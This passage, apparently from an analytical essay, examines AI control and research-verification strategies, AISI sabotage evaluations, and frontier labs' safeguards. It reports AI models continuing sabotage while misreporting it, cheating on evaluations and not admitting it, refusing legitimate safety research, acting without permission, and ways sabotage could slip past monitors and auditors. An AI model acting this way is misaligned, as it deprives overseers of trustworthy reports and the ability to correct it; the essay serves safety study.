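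Shlegeris called the post a reasonable account of control's limitations, but a very unconvincing argument for giving control less than about 20% of safety research effort. He thought stopping early AIs from escaping or massively sabotaging research was "quite robustly good", partly because an escaped AI might push developers into building a superintelligence they could not control. He admitted that he had never justified a figure in detail. He also counts getting useful research out of scheming AIs as part of control, so some of his 20% would go to verifying research.

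About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had found their main disagreement but never argued it out. Wentworth expects scheming in early AI to be unlikely, or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite. In a separate exchange, Shlegeris suggested that slop would be much harder to fix if the AIs were also scheming. Wentworth did not dispute this, but doubted that early AIs would scheme enough, or well enough, for it to be the main problem. Both views support putting a lot of effort into checking research, since Wentworth fears slop and Shlegeris fears sabotage, but the two disagree much more about containment.

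### What a billion dollars would buy

A commenter on Wentworth's post gave an example with invented numbers. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% at the early stage and 99% at the superintelligence stage. The chance of surviving both is then 0.90 × 0.01, or 0.9%. Suppose also that a billion dollars can buy either enough control research to halve the early risk or enough alignment research to lower the later risk by one percentage point.

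| Spending | Early risk | Later risk | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 10% | 99% | 0.9% |
| $1 billion on control | 5% | 99% | 0.95% |
| $1 billion on alignment | 10% | 98% | 1.8% |
| $1 billion on each | 5% | 98% | 1.9% |

The commenter concluded that both purchases are very cost-effective, that the world should spend billions on each, and that Wentworth's model is therefore not really a case against control. The commenter is right about cost-effectiveness, because with about eight billion people alive, even the 0.05-point gain from control would save four million lives on average, at about $250 each.

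But the numbers strongly support Wentworth's view of how to divide a limited budget. The billion spent on alignment raises the chance of survival by 0.9 percentage points, eighteen times as much as the billion spent on control. Even if control eliminated the early risk, the chance of survival would rise only to 1.0%, because nearly everyone saved would die at the later stage.

The commenter assumed that each billion dollars roughly doubles the odds of surviving one stage, from 9:1 to 19:1 for the early stage and from 1:99 to 1:49 for the later one. On that assumption, the next billion should always go to whichever stage is riskier. The first ten billion would go to alignment, raising the chance of surviving both stages to about 82%, and the eleventh would go to control. Even if the later risk is only 50%, a billion dollars would raise survival from 45% to 60% if spent on alignment, but only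 to 47.5% if spent on control.

The weak point is the assumption that money reduces risk equally well at both stages. Control researchers think developers can protect themselves against early schemers without any fundamental breakthrough, whereas Wentworth says nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. If a billion dollars of alignment research lowered the later risk only from 99% to 98.94%, the two purchases would be equally good. Nobody can say with any confidence which figure is closer to the truth.

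The calculation also assumes that the stages are independent, but a scheming early AI could spoil the alignment research that the later stage depends on. Control might therefore reduce both risks. To match the benefit of the alignment spending, the billion spent on control would have to halve the early risk and also lower the later risk to about 98.1%. Containment seems unlikely to achieve this, because it does little for the quality of research. Research verification could more plausibly do so, because it improves alignment research whether or not the AI is scheming. This difference is hard to see in the commenter's two categories, because verification belongs partly to each.

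Other readers questioned the 99% figure. One argued that early AI only has to help build successors at least as trustworthy as people, which is notably easier than aligning superintelligence. Another suggested that AIs between the two stages might produce evidence of danger convincing enough to make developers slow down. Either outcome would lower the later risk considerably, but both depend on people being able to trust an AI's research findings.

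### Do models sabotage safety research?

AISI has looked for sabotage of safety research in two studies, the second published in April 2026. In the first, the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 acted as research assistants inside a frontier developer. Another AI played the users and made up the results of the models' commands. AISI varied the purpose of the research, the type of work, whether the work would alter the model itself, and whether the model worked alone. For example, a model might have to choose a monitor, or write training data that would make an AI less inclined to preserve itself. Every scenario gave the model ways to do the job badly on purpose.

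AISI found no confirmed cases of sabotage. An automated grader flagged a few, but people who read a sample of these judged all of the sample to be false alarms, usually because the model had given a sensible reason for a poor choice.

However, Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, depending mostly on its purpose. They objected to weakening a model's self-preservation, taking part in their own training, and making sweeping changes without human approval. Whether the work would alter the model itself made no overall difference. Sonnet 4.5 even refused to format some text for AISI's own study. Refusals waste time, but they are much less dangerous than sabotage because the developer can see them.

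The later study by Kirk, Souly and colleagues, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, tested four newer Claude models. AISI reports that it used 297 scenarios. The study again found no unprompted sabotage, and the two newest models, Mythos Preview and an early version of Opus 4.7, almost never refused. All four sometimes completed only part of a task.

The researchers also added a continuation test. They started each model partway through a task that another model had begun to sabotage, then recorded whether it corrected the problem or actively continued the sabotage. They compared each model's private reasoning with what it told the user.

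| Model | Unprompted sabotage | Continued another model's sabotage | Share of those cases in which its reasoning and its output did not match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | None | 7% | 65% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | None | 4% | 5–8% |
| Opus 4.6 | None | 3% | 5–8% |
| Opus 4.7 (early version) | None | 0% | No cases |

The continuation rates matter to a developer whose agents take over one another's work, because sabotage started by one agent could spread to others. They are weaker evidence about whether a model would start sabotaging by itself. Kirk and colleagues found that the models seldom recognised that they had not written the earlier steps, so they may have been continuing what looked like their own plan. Mythos Preview's tendency to present the sabotage as normal work is more worrying, and AISI does not know what causes it.

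### What a clean result can show

Finding no unprompted sabotage is decent evidence that these models do not sabotage safety research routinely or indiscriminately, but it cannot rule out occasional sabotage. If each of the 297 scenarios counted as one independent trial, finding none would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. In a company whose agents complete a million tasks a month, a 1% rate could mean 10,000 sabotaged tasks a month, which is enough for a diffuse threat.

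It also cannot rule out a model that sabotages research only when it is confident of getting away with it. When AISI asked, all the models in the later study could reliably tell its scenarios from real use. Opus 4.7 had the cleanest record, but its 0% is hard to interpret because the model raised the possibility of a test unusually often without prompting. In the case study, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned possible testing in 36.3% of cases when it could reason first. GPT-5 never did, but AISI could not see its reasoning. However, models often mentioned a test and then worked as if the situation were real, so suspicion does not always change behaviour.

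A clean result is also only as reliable as the grader. AISI told its graders what sabotage might look like in each scenario, but it had no confirmed cases to tune them on.

Another approach is to audit the model rather than its work. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to openly sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three and did not wrongly accuse either of two harmless models. This makes it less likely that current models are openly sabotaging their developer, but a scheming model would hide its sabotage.

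None of these results covers the newest models. Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. A developer should therefore repeat such tests for each model it relies on. Until then, the results slightly weaken the case for checks that can catch only sabotage, but do not affect the case for checking honest work.

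Dishonest shortcuts are far easier to find than sabotage. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that AISI ran five leading models through 475 tests of hacking ability each, and all five cheated. When AISI asked the models about the cheating, they both described it and called it wrong less than half the time. AISI does not think they meant to deceive anyone, but warns that cheating is especially dangerous where success is hard to verify, such as in safety research. More capable models cheated no less than weaker ones, so developers can't count on the next generation to stop cheating.

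### Which research can a developer check?

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Experts can verify the result of a crisp task and agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks have no clear standard of success, though some are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. The AISI researchers worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, because neither the reviewer nor an AI trained on the reviewer's opinions will notice the error.

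| AI-written work | What a check can settle | What remains a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Whether it passes its tests | Whether the tests cover what matters |
| Repeatable experiment | Whether the result recurs | Whether the experiment measures the right thing |
| Machine-checked proof | Whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions | Whether the assumptions fit the real system |
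| Forecast | Whether it comes true, eventually | Whether to act on it before then |
| New concept or theory | Whether it contradicts itself | Whether it is true or useful |
| Choice of research direction | Very little for months or years | Whether another direction would have been better |
| Overall verdict that a model is safe | Whether the cited results are correct | How much they prove together |

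Machine-checked proofs are the most secure item in the table. A computer verifies every step, so it does not matter whether the AI that wrote the proof was careless or hostile. One of Wentworth's readers hoped that developers could avoid slop this way. But a proof about an AI's safety applies to a mathematical description of the AI, and someone still has to decide whether that description is accurate.

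Research with a numerical score is also fairly easy to check. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) describes a team of automated researchers working on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model trains a stronger one. The usual score is the share of the performance gap between the two models that the training recovers, and the team reached 0.97. This figure is straightforward to check, but it is harder to decide what it implies for superintelligence. Bowkis and colleagues expect AIs to start inventing such scores. A flaw in a score would then affect every later study that tried to raise it.

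Even work that looks clear-cut involves many judgement calls. An agent that tests a model by attacking it has to choose which behaviour to look for, how to set up the situation and how to present the results. A reviewer could confirm that the code ran correctly and still miss a poor choice in any of these.

Alignment research has more of these problems than research on making AI more capable. A developer can measure directly whether a new model is better at programming, but it cannot safely test whether a model would cause a catastrophe by giving it the chance. It has to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. In most sciences, later work eventually exposes mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. But a developer that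 wrongly concludes its model is safe may release it before anyone finds the error.

An AI's brilliance at mathematics doesn't justify trusting its alignment research. A reader raised this case with Wentworth, who expects the same AIs to make real breakthroughs where checking is easy and to produce slop on alignment. Where checking is hard, training rewards whatever appeals to the evaluators, even when they are mistaken.

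Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* discusses Anthropic's report on those models, which lists the ways Mythos 5 falls short of human researchers. By far the most common was stating a guess as fact without verifying it, and another was skipping checks that would have taken little effort. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Greenblatt writes that AIs seem to barely try on conceptual work that is very hard to check, and blames the way developers grade such work during training.

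Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues tried to measure this kind of ability in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (2026). Their index tests how well models rate philosophical and strategic arguments, whether their opinions are logically consistent, and how they reason about decision theory. In August, Claude Opus 5 had the best score, 73.6, where guessing earns 0 and the realistic maximum is about 91. Scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024. Rating arguments counts for 60% of the index. This part compares a model's ratings with those of a few experts, one of whom rated nearly all the arguments, so a high score on it mainly shows that the model agrees with them. That is useful to know, but the score would not reveal a mistake the experts share.

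### When sound results add up to a wrong conclusion

A developer could check every paper, find no errors, and still badly misjudge its model. Bowkis and colleagues point out that copies of one AI have the same training and often use the same methods and assumptions in their papers. If one of those assumptions is false, many papers will be wrong for the same reason.

Suppose a developer starts with a 25% chance that its next model is scheming. Its agents then write ten papers, each with a result that is twice as likely if the model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.03%. If all ten depend on the same assumption and amount to one piece of evidence, it falls only to 14%. A reviewer looking for errors in each paper would not notice that the papers share an assumption.

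In that case, an eleventh paper of the same kind would add nothing, but one equally strong result from an unrelated method would lower the chance to about 8%. A developer should therefore put some of its effort into finding out what its pieces of evidence have in common and getting some results from different models, different methods or people working without AI.

The volume of AI-written research makes this harder. Letting an AI pick the few papers that matter would make the evidence easier to weigh, but people would have to trust its selection. Bowkis and colleagues suggest, as one of several ideas for further research, asking an agent to produce a few new studies that capture what a large body of work has learned. A separate agent would try to predict the original papers' conclusions from the new studies alone. The better its predictions, the less people would lose by checking only the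 new studies.

### Do checks against slop also catch deliberate flaws?

Checks such as repeating an experiment can expose both honest mistakes and sabotage, but a saboteur would choose the flaws that reviewers are least likely to find, while honest mistakes are more scattered. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that human auditors scored 0.59 at telling sabotaged research from honest research, where guessing scores 0.5. The human auditors fully identified 17% of the deliberate flaws, compared with 32% for the best AI auditor.

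The difference between slop and sabotage may shrink as training improves. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training an AI on human approval removes the errors people notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI may also make mistakes that no person would, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing the experiment's purpose to the model being tested. Honest errors would then be nearly as hard to find as deliberate ones, and both would require the same improvements in checking.

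As a low-effort check, Shlegeris proposed asking an AI the same question twice in different words and comparing its explanations, since a liar would struggle to invent the same false answer both times. Wentworth objected that the AI would make a subtle, natural mistake or repeat an error that most experts already believe, rather than choose an answer at random, so both answers would agree. Asking twice probably catches arbitrary lies and careless slips. A differently trained model might catch some of the natural mistakes, but neither method would do much about an error shared by the experts who trained and graded the AIs.

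An invented example suggests that much of the benefit of checking comes from catching honest errors. Suppose a decision to release a model depends on five experiments, each with a 10% chance of a serious honest error. There is also a 10% chance that the AI has deliberately spoiled one of them. A check that catches 60% of honest errors and 20% of deliberate ones would lower the chance of at least one undetected honest error from 41% to 18%, but the chance of undetected sabotage only from 10% to 8%.

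A developer that thinks scheming is likely should therefore not assume the same check protects it. The developer could have a small team repeat the most important experiments from scratch, without seeing the AI's code, and spend more on audits of the model itself.

Sabotage would also probably damage safety research more than other work. One of Wentworth's readers noted that secretly underperforming may be harder for an AI in capability research, where success is easier to measure. A scheming AI could help its developer build stronger models quickly while the research meant to make them safe fell behind. But readers disagreed about whether such an AI would want stronger successors, since they might not share its goals.

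### Deferring to AI on work that nobody can check

Extra checking of conceptual and strategic work may eventually achieve very little. The developer can leave such work to people, do without it, or trust an AI to do it. Greenblatt put this kind of work sixth in the 2025 ranking, but has since written about it at length with Julian Stastny in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026). They use "full deference" to mean letting AIs do almost all the work of aligning their successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions.

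Greenblatt and Stastny's plan has three steps. The developer first rules out anything that would make tests of the AI's behaviour seriously misleading, above all scheming, but also tampering with the training data and a tendency to act differently in obvious tests. It then builds tests of how well the AI does hard, open-ended work, and whether it does that work in people's interests. Finally, it uses those tests to improve the AI without teaching it merely to pass them. For most of the post, they assume that the developer has already dealt with scheming, although they consider that a large part of the difficulty.

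Deference can also be partial. A developer could trust AIs with some tasks while keeping control measures for others, or let people make the strategic choices until later AIs were good enough to make them. Redwood Research favours deferring to AIs that are only slightly more capable than the job requires, because weaker AIs are less likely to scheme and easier to oversee. The hope is that an AI that starts out trustworthy and wise enough will make its successors even more trustworthy and wise.

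The post's guess is that AIs given a good start would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with perhaps a month's lead over outside threats. This offers limited reassurance, because getting a good start is the hard part. According to the post, deferring to AIs in a rush would be hugely risky, and more time would be much better.

Verifying research cannot make full deference safe, because the developer defers on the work it cannot check. But it can help show whether an AI has earned that trust. Bowkis and colleagues suggest practising on questions where the testers know the answer. These could come from work that an expert can judge but a non-expert can't, or from research finished after the AI's training data ends. A developer could have non-experts assess the AI's work on these questions with various kinds of help, then compare their verdicts with the known answers. This would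 also give a rough measure of how much a given amount of checking achieves, which is the yield in the earlier model.

### Where to put the checking effort

Automated checks should come first, because they need little human attention. A developer can require code to pass tests, agents to attach the raw data behind every claim, and a different model to repeat each experiment. Mythos 5 often stated guesses as facts, so even the simplest of these checks would probably find many problems.

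People who can judge research are much scarcer. Suppose a company's agents produce 1,000 results a month and an expert needs a day to review each one. Reviewing them all would take about 50 experts. If only 20 of the results affect a decision about training or releasing a model, one expert could review those. Two more could review a random sample of 40 from the rest. If 5% of the rest had a serious flaw, the sample would have an 87% chance of including at least one of them.

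People should decide which results are important enough for full review, since an AI that made the choice could steer attention away from its own mistakes. The random sample guards against bad choices by anyone and shows whether the automated checks are working.

The company could judge whether it is checking enough by having two experts review the same batch separately. If one finds 12 serious flaws, the other finds 10, and 6 are the same, the batch probably contains about 12 × 10 / 6 = 20 serious flaws. Together the experts have found 16, so about four remain. If the estimate of missed flaws stays high, the company needs more or better checking. The estimate is too low if the experts share blind spots, which they probably do, and it could be much too low if an AI is hiding flaws on purpose.

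If the company can't find enough qualified reviewers, it can slow down the research. Results that nobody has time to assess do little to improve safety decisions, and a large backlog pressures reviewers to approve work quickly. Agents could use the computing power to repeat the 20 important results instead of producing hundreds more.

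## What do OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic put first?

None of the three companies ranks threats the way Greenblatt does, but they are clearer about which safeguards they rely on most. OpenAI puts containment and monitoring first while it trains a model, then relies more on alignment once people are using it. Google DeepMind treats alignment as its main defence and plans to strengthen its monitoring as models get better at hiding and at doing harm. Anthropic doesn't rank its safeguards, but it is the most explicit of the three about spoiled safety research, which it lists first among routes to catastrophe.

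All three have planned in much more detail for stopping harmful actions than for checking whether an AI's research is right.

### The threats they name

Anthropic publishes the most detailed lists. Its sabotage risk reports divide the danger into "pathways", which are things an AI could do that would set up a later catastrophe. The table compares the pilot report (2025) with the reports on Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). The numbers are Anthropic's, but the last column is an inference from the definitions of concentrated and diffuse threats.

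| Pathway | Pilot | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Harmful actions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse underperformance on safety research | 1 | 1 | 1 | Many |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | 2 | 2 | 2 | Few |
| Hidden flaws in code that help future misaligned models | 3 | 3 | 3 | Few |
| Poisoned training data for future models | 4 | 4 | 4 | Few |
| Leaks that damage the developer | 5 | – | – | Few |
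| Self-exfiltration | 6 | 5 | 5 | Few |
| Lasting rogue internal deployment | 7 | 6 | 6 | Few to start it |
| Sabotage of research at other large AI developers | 8 | 7 | – | Few or many |
| Sabotage of decisions in major governments | 9 | 8 | – | Few or many |

The table does not show that Anthropic worries most about diffuse underperformance, because a numbered list is not necessarily a ranking. Five of the six pathways in the April report might need only a few harmful actions. But four of the six involve spoiled work of some kind, and a developer would have to inspect that work to find the damage. A company could therefore believe that most of its risk comes from concentrated threats and still have good reason to put most of its effort into checking what its AIs produce.

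The list also depends on what Anthropic counts as a catastrophe. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report* explains that the list included a pathway about leaks because Anthropic believes its own work makes catastrophe less likely, so it counted serious damage to the company as contributing to catastrophe. Anthropic had dropped that pathway by February.

Google DeepMind's roadmap starts from what a disloyal employee could do and sorts the threats into three groups: loss of control, work sabotage and direct harm. Fortune gives a hidden internal deployment as an example of loss of control, and the theft of model weights as an example of direct harm. Greenblatt put both examples in one cluster because both break a security rule. Google DeepMind does not rank its groups, but work sabotage has its own group, so a team that planned for each group would be unlikely to overlook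 it.

The roadmap is not fully independent of Redwood's thinking, since Shah and Flynn thank Greenblatt, Shlegeris and Stastny in their acknowledgements. Agreement between Google DeepMind and Redwood is therefore weaker evidence than if they had worked separately.

OpenAI mostly describes bad behaviour that it has seen or can test for. In December 2026, OpenAI listed five kinds of failure covered by its recent tests:

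- getting round restrictions
- misleading users about obstacles to a task
- taking improper actions, such as exposing sensitive data
- carrying out unauthorised requests from other agents
- breaking the company's rules for how models should behave

The list does not include sabotage of research. The closest item is misleading users, because a model that hid a missing data file could leave a researcher with a false result.

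OpenAI's formal policies also give research sabotage little prominence. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, classed deliberate underperformance and undermining safeguards as research categories, which are areas for further study, not risks with thresholds that trigger action. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements, applies to internal deployment in some cases where a model might get around human oversight. It lists loss of control among the areas it covers, alongside cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and weapons of mass destruction.

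### Which safeguards they rely on most

OpenAI comes closest to stating an order of priority. It has four layers of protection: alignment, sealed environments, safeguards that block harmful actions, and monitoring. A model moves from research to use by staff and then to public release, and OpenAI requires a safety review before each move. As a model advances, the company relies less on sealed environments and monitoring and more on alignment and system-level controls.

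This order suits concentrated threats better than diffuse ones. An AI mostly gets the chance to sabotage safety research, a diffuse threat, when staff use it for real work, which is when OpenAI relies more heavily on alignment. If the model is scheming, alignment has already failed and testing failed to detect it. Sealed environments do little to prevent a misleading experiment, and safeguards that block forbidden actions don't help because the AI can produce one without taking any. That leaves monitoring, which OpenAI now applies to every internal deployment that uses tools.

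In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models, though the figure varied a lot between kinds of work. It has published no similar figure for checking research, so outsiders cannot tell how it divides its effort between the two.

After the July break-in, OpenAI chose to give safety and alignment work priority in moving its research to more secure environments. It had stopped much of its research until it could make the move. Moving safety work first should reduce how much containment disrupts it, but doesn't show whether the research is sound.

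Google DeepMind's Shah and Flynn call alignment the primary defence and control a backup. They compare this to a driving instructor who trusts the student but has a second set of controls. AI systems that the company trusts more than the agent review its reasoning, plans and actions, and can step in before it does damage. The company also gives an agent more permissions as the agent builds a record of good behaviour.

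That last rule is weak against a scheming AI, which could behave well until it had the permissions it wanted. Flynn's proposal for access control would limit the damage. He told Fortune that permissions based on an employee's role work badly for agents, because one agent may do the work of several roles in an hour. He would rather have permissions change with the task, so that an agent could open a database for one job and lose access minutes later. Even a trusted AI would then have little access at any one time, though enough to spoil the experiment it was running.

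Anthropic relies on several safeguards without saying which matters most. According to NDTV Profit, those in the Opus 4.6 report are manual code review, automated monitoring, sealed environments for some work, protection of model weights and channels for staff to report problems. The Mythos Preview report adds AI-assisted code review and classifiers that block actions during internal use. Most of these safeguards would work best against theft, escape or bad code.

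Anthropic also counts limits on the spread of complex plans as a protection. An AI that wanted to keep a rogue deployment running for months would probably need to pass instructions between many copies of itself, so these limits could be a serious obstacle. Underperforming on research needs less coordination. If every copy is inclined to do safety research badly, each can do so without a plan.

### What triggers stronger safeguards

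All three companies add safeguards as models become more capable, but they measure different abilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires a model that reaches a High threshold to have adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches a Critical threshold must also have them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

OpenAI applied this reasoning on 7 August 2026, when it decided that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking and extended monitoring to everything Astra did with tools. It already required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as one called Sol. Extending the monitoring was a sensible response to the risk of a break-in, but hacking ability is a poor guide to whether a model could spoil an experiment without anyone noticing. A company that waited for a model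 to reach a hacking threshold could therefore start guarding its research too late.

Google DeepMind's main policy on severe risks, the Frontier Safety Framework, sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm unless it has extra safeguards. Some of these levels concern a model's ability to speed up AI research. The company already conducted safety case reviews before releasing models to the public, and *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) extended them to large internal deployments of models that reach the advanced research levels. In April 2026 the company added lower "tracked" levels in some areas to spot less extreme risks sooner.

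The control roadmap measures two abilities separately. A model's skill at evading detection sets the detection level, from D1 to D4, while its skill at carrying out attacks sets the level of prevention and response, from R1 to R3. For example, a model that was good at hiding its reasoning but poor at hacking would need advanced detection, although people could review its work after a delay. If it were instead good at hacking but bad at hiding its reasoning, it would need simpler detection and a way to block its actions immediately.

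A research saboteur looks much more like the model that is good at hiding. With two scales, Google DeepMind can therefore strengthen its defences against diffuse threats without adding instant blocking everywhere. At present the company mostly reads what models write as they reason. Shah and Flynn expect this to stop being enough once models learn to conceal their reasoning, and say the company will then need to analyse their behaviour and perhaps inspect their inner workings.

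The roadmap is still partly a plan. Fortune reports that the company calls it "v0.1" and hopes to make it part of the Frontier Safety Framework later. It contains about 15 safeguards, and Flynn said a significant amount was already in place, particularly access control, detection and monitoring of written reasoning.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of safety commitments, originally said that once a model passed a certain threshold, the company would have to identify the most pressing risks from misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to an acceptable level. Anthropic wrote its pilot report before any model had reached that threshold. NDTV Profit reports that the company did much the same for Opus 4.6, which was close to the threshold, rather than argue about whether the model had crossed it. Reporting early is a better rule for research sabotage, because a developer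 that waits for proof that a model can do research unaided may already have let it do a lot.

Bad behaviour can also be a trigger. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was not always honest about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking for permission. The dishonesty is particularly relevant to research, where people often rely on an agent's own account of its work. But OpenAI planned to train the same underlying model further, so withholding this version did not settle how far staff could trust its successors.

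### How Anthropic rates its pathways

Of the three, only Anthropic regularly publishes ratings of its overall risk from misalignment. It rated the risk very low but not fully negligible in the 2025 pilot, and used nearly the same words for Opus 4.6. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August the company raised its rating from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

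The pilot was most reassuring about pathways that an AI could complete only by acting reliably and undetected for a long time. The diffuse sabotage at the top of the list may be more worrying than this reasoning implies. An AI that spoils research a little at a time can fail often, since most people would take a failed attempt for a mistake. It doesn't need to be nearly as reliable as an AI hiding a rogue deployment, which one discovery could end.

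Anthropic's evidence on Opus 4.6 included alignment audits, studies of the model's internal workings and simulated situations meant to bring out deception. Anthropic found no sign of consistent hidden goals, but the model was better than earlier ones at quietly carrying out a side task when told to, and it sometimes behaved differently when it recognised a test. Both findings make the lack of such signs less convincing as evidence against research sabotage, because a saboteur would need to act quietly and know when people were checking.

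Anthropic also argued that successful sabotage would take a series of actions that its safeguards could detect. How much this helps depends on how often harmful actions are recognised. If an AI needs 100 harmful actions and each has a 1% chance of being recognised, the chance of catching at least one is about 63%. If each has a 0.1% chance, that falls to about 10%. The argument therefore works well for escape attempts, which are easy to recognise, but is much weaker for subtle flaws in experiments.

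METR reviewed both the pilot and the Opus 4.6 report, and Anthropic also reviewed the pilot internally. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* records that the team behind it largely agreed with both reviews but did not share every concern. Anthropic published the pilot report before settling the remaining disagreements. METR (2025) set out the original nine pathways, and METR (2026) examined the later list of eight.

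In the 2026 review, METR added that it was more confident in its conclusion because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence against crude and frequent misbehaviour, but weak evidence about research sabotage, because most users do not ask the model to do a frontier developer's safety research. Even break-ins can go unnoticed for longer than a few weeks, and Anthropic had not yet discovered Claude's January break-in when METR wrote its review.

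The higher rating in August has a similar limitation, because the break-ins that led to it provided little evidence about spoiled research. A single rating for all misalignment can therefore rise with evidence about concentrated threats even if the estimate for diffuse threats stays the same. Separate ratings for each pathway would be much more useful for dividing effort.

The August report again covers eight pathways, and Anthropic argues that the risk from naturally arising misalignment outside them is low. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outside analysis of the report, objects that this amounts to saying the company tried hard to think of pathways and these were the best it could find. It also questions whether deliberate misalignment, engineered by a person, is unlikely just because it would be difficult and few people would want to do it.

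The objection about missing pathways seems fair, since Anthropic's list went from nine pathways to eight, then six, then back to eight in less than a year. If the list might be incomplete, a company should put some effort into safeguards that don't depend on it, such as full records of what agents did.

Still, Anthropic has given outsiders more to criticise than most companies would. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz called the company's 186-page report moderately reassuring overall, mainly because it revealed mistakes Anthropic had no duty to disclose. He was reassured partly by Anthropic's honesty, which does not mean the mistakes were harmless.

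### OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases

OpenAI does not publish a comparable list of pathways, but it has started to require a written argument that its training is safe. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company would like these to become full safety cases, like those in aviation or nuclear power, but calls that an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

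The technical guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes several of them. Developers should:

- use agents and people to remove training tasks that reward cheating
- attack their own sealed environments with partly trained models
- store records of what agents did where nobody can alter them
- keep automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training does not teach it to hide that reasoning from monitors

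The guidelines on staff may matter as much. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone other than the author of a safety case must look for flaws in it and write a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the training run. The leader responsible for the training is held accountable for the safety case in performance reviews.

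Suppose three leaders each have an even chance of noticing a fatal flaw, and any one of them can veto the run. If they notice independently, at least one will spot the flaw 87.5% of the time, whereas a majority would spot it only half the time. But they all read the same document, so they may well miss the same things. The dissenting report is probably the more valuable safeguard, provided its author has time to look at the evidence and not just the argument.

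That author would also be well placed to look for spoiled research. If AI agents ran the experiments behind a safety case, somebody should identify which results came from the model under review or a closely related model, and repeat the most important ones without using those models. OpenAI's guidelines would give auditors enough access to verify the evidence, which would make this check possible.

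However, the guidelines apply to reinforcement learning but not to later use of the model, inside or outside the company. An AI would do most of its useful research in internal deployment, so even a perfect safety case for training would leave most opportunities for research sabotage uncovered.

When OpenAI published the guidelines, it was still putting them into practice and had not finished the framework that would formalize them. Some of the measures are now in force. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central system that OpenAI announced in November. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case, and if Control Room fails, no research job can run. Control Room can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, compared with nearly two and a half hours in September. Stopping jobs faster does not help people decide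 whether to stop them, which is the harder problem with research.

Mowshowitz was unsure whether the guidelines would be enough, but thought that OpenAI would be "miles ahead" of present practice if it carried them out in full. Outside assessors may help to show whether it does. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that the company signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims:

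- training did not encourage models to subvert their developer
- strong tests do not bring out subversion
- models have not attempted it during internal use
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it

The claim about internal use is the one that OpenAI's training guidelines leave out, and it could cover research sabotage. It is hard to establish, because investigators might find no sabotage whether the model was loyal or just good at hiding it. The claim about detection therefore matters more. If Apollo found that monitors often missed deliberately planted flaws, a clean record of internal use would be very weak evidence that the model was loyal.

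Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. Anthropic had made the same promise earlier.

### What they would do about spoiled research

Google DeepMind has given the clearest public description of the problem. Shah told Fortune that an AI could sabotage work through persuasion, by "presenting flawed results and hiding the flaws" so that people draw the wrong conclusions. According to the roadmap, this is among the hardest kinds of harm to detect.

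For example, an agent might test a new safety method on ten models, find that it works on seven, and write a convincing report that leaves out the other three. The agent would have broken no security rule, and every number in its report would be correct. A developer could catch the omission by requiring the agent to list all its experiments before running them, then having software compare the list with the report. Monitoring the agent's reasoning might also work if the agent wrote down why it left out the three results. Kirk and colleagues' continuation test showed that such evidence sometimes exists.

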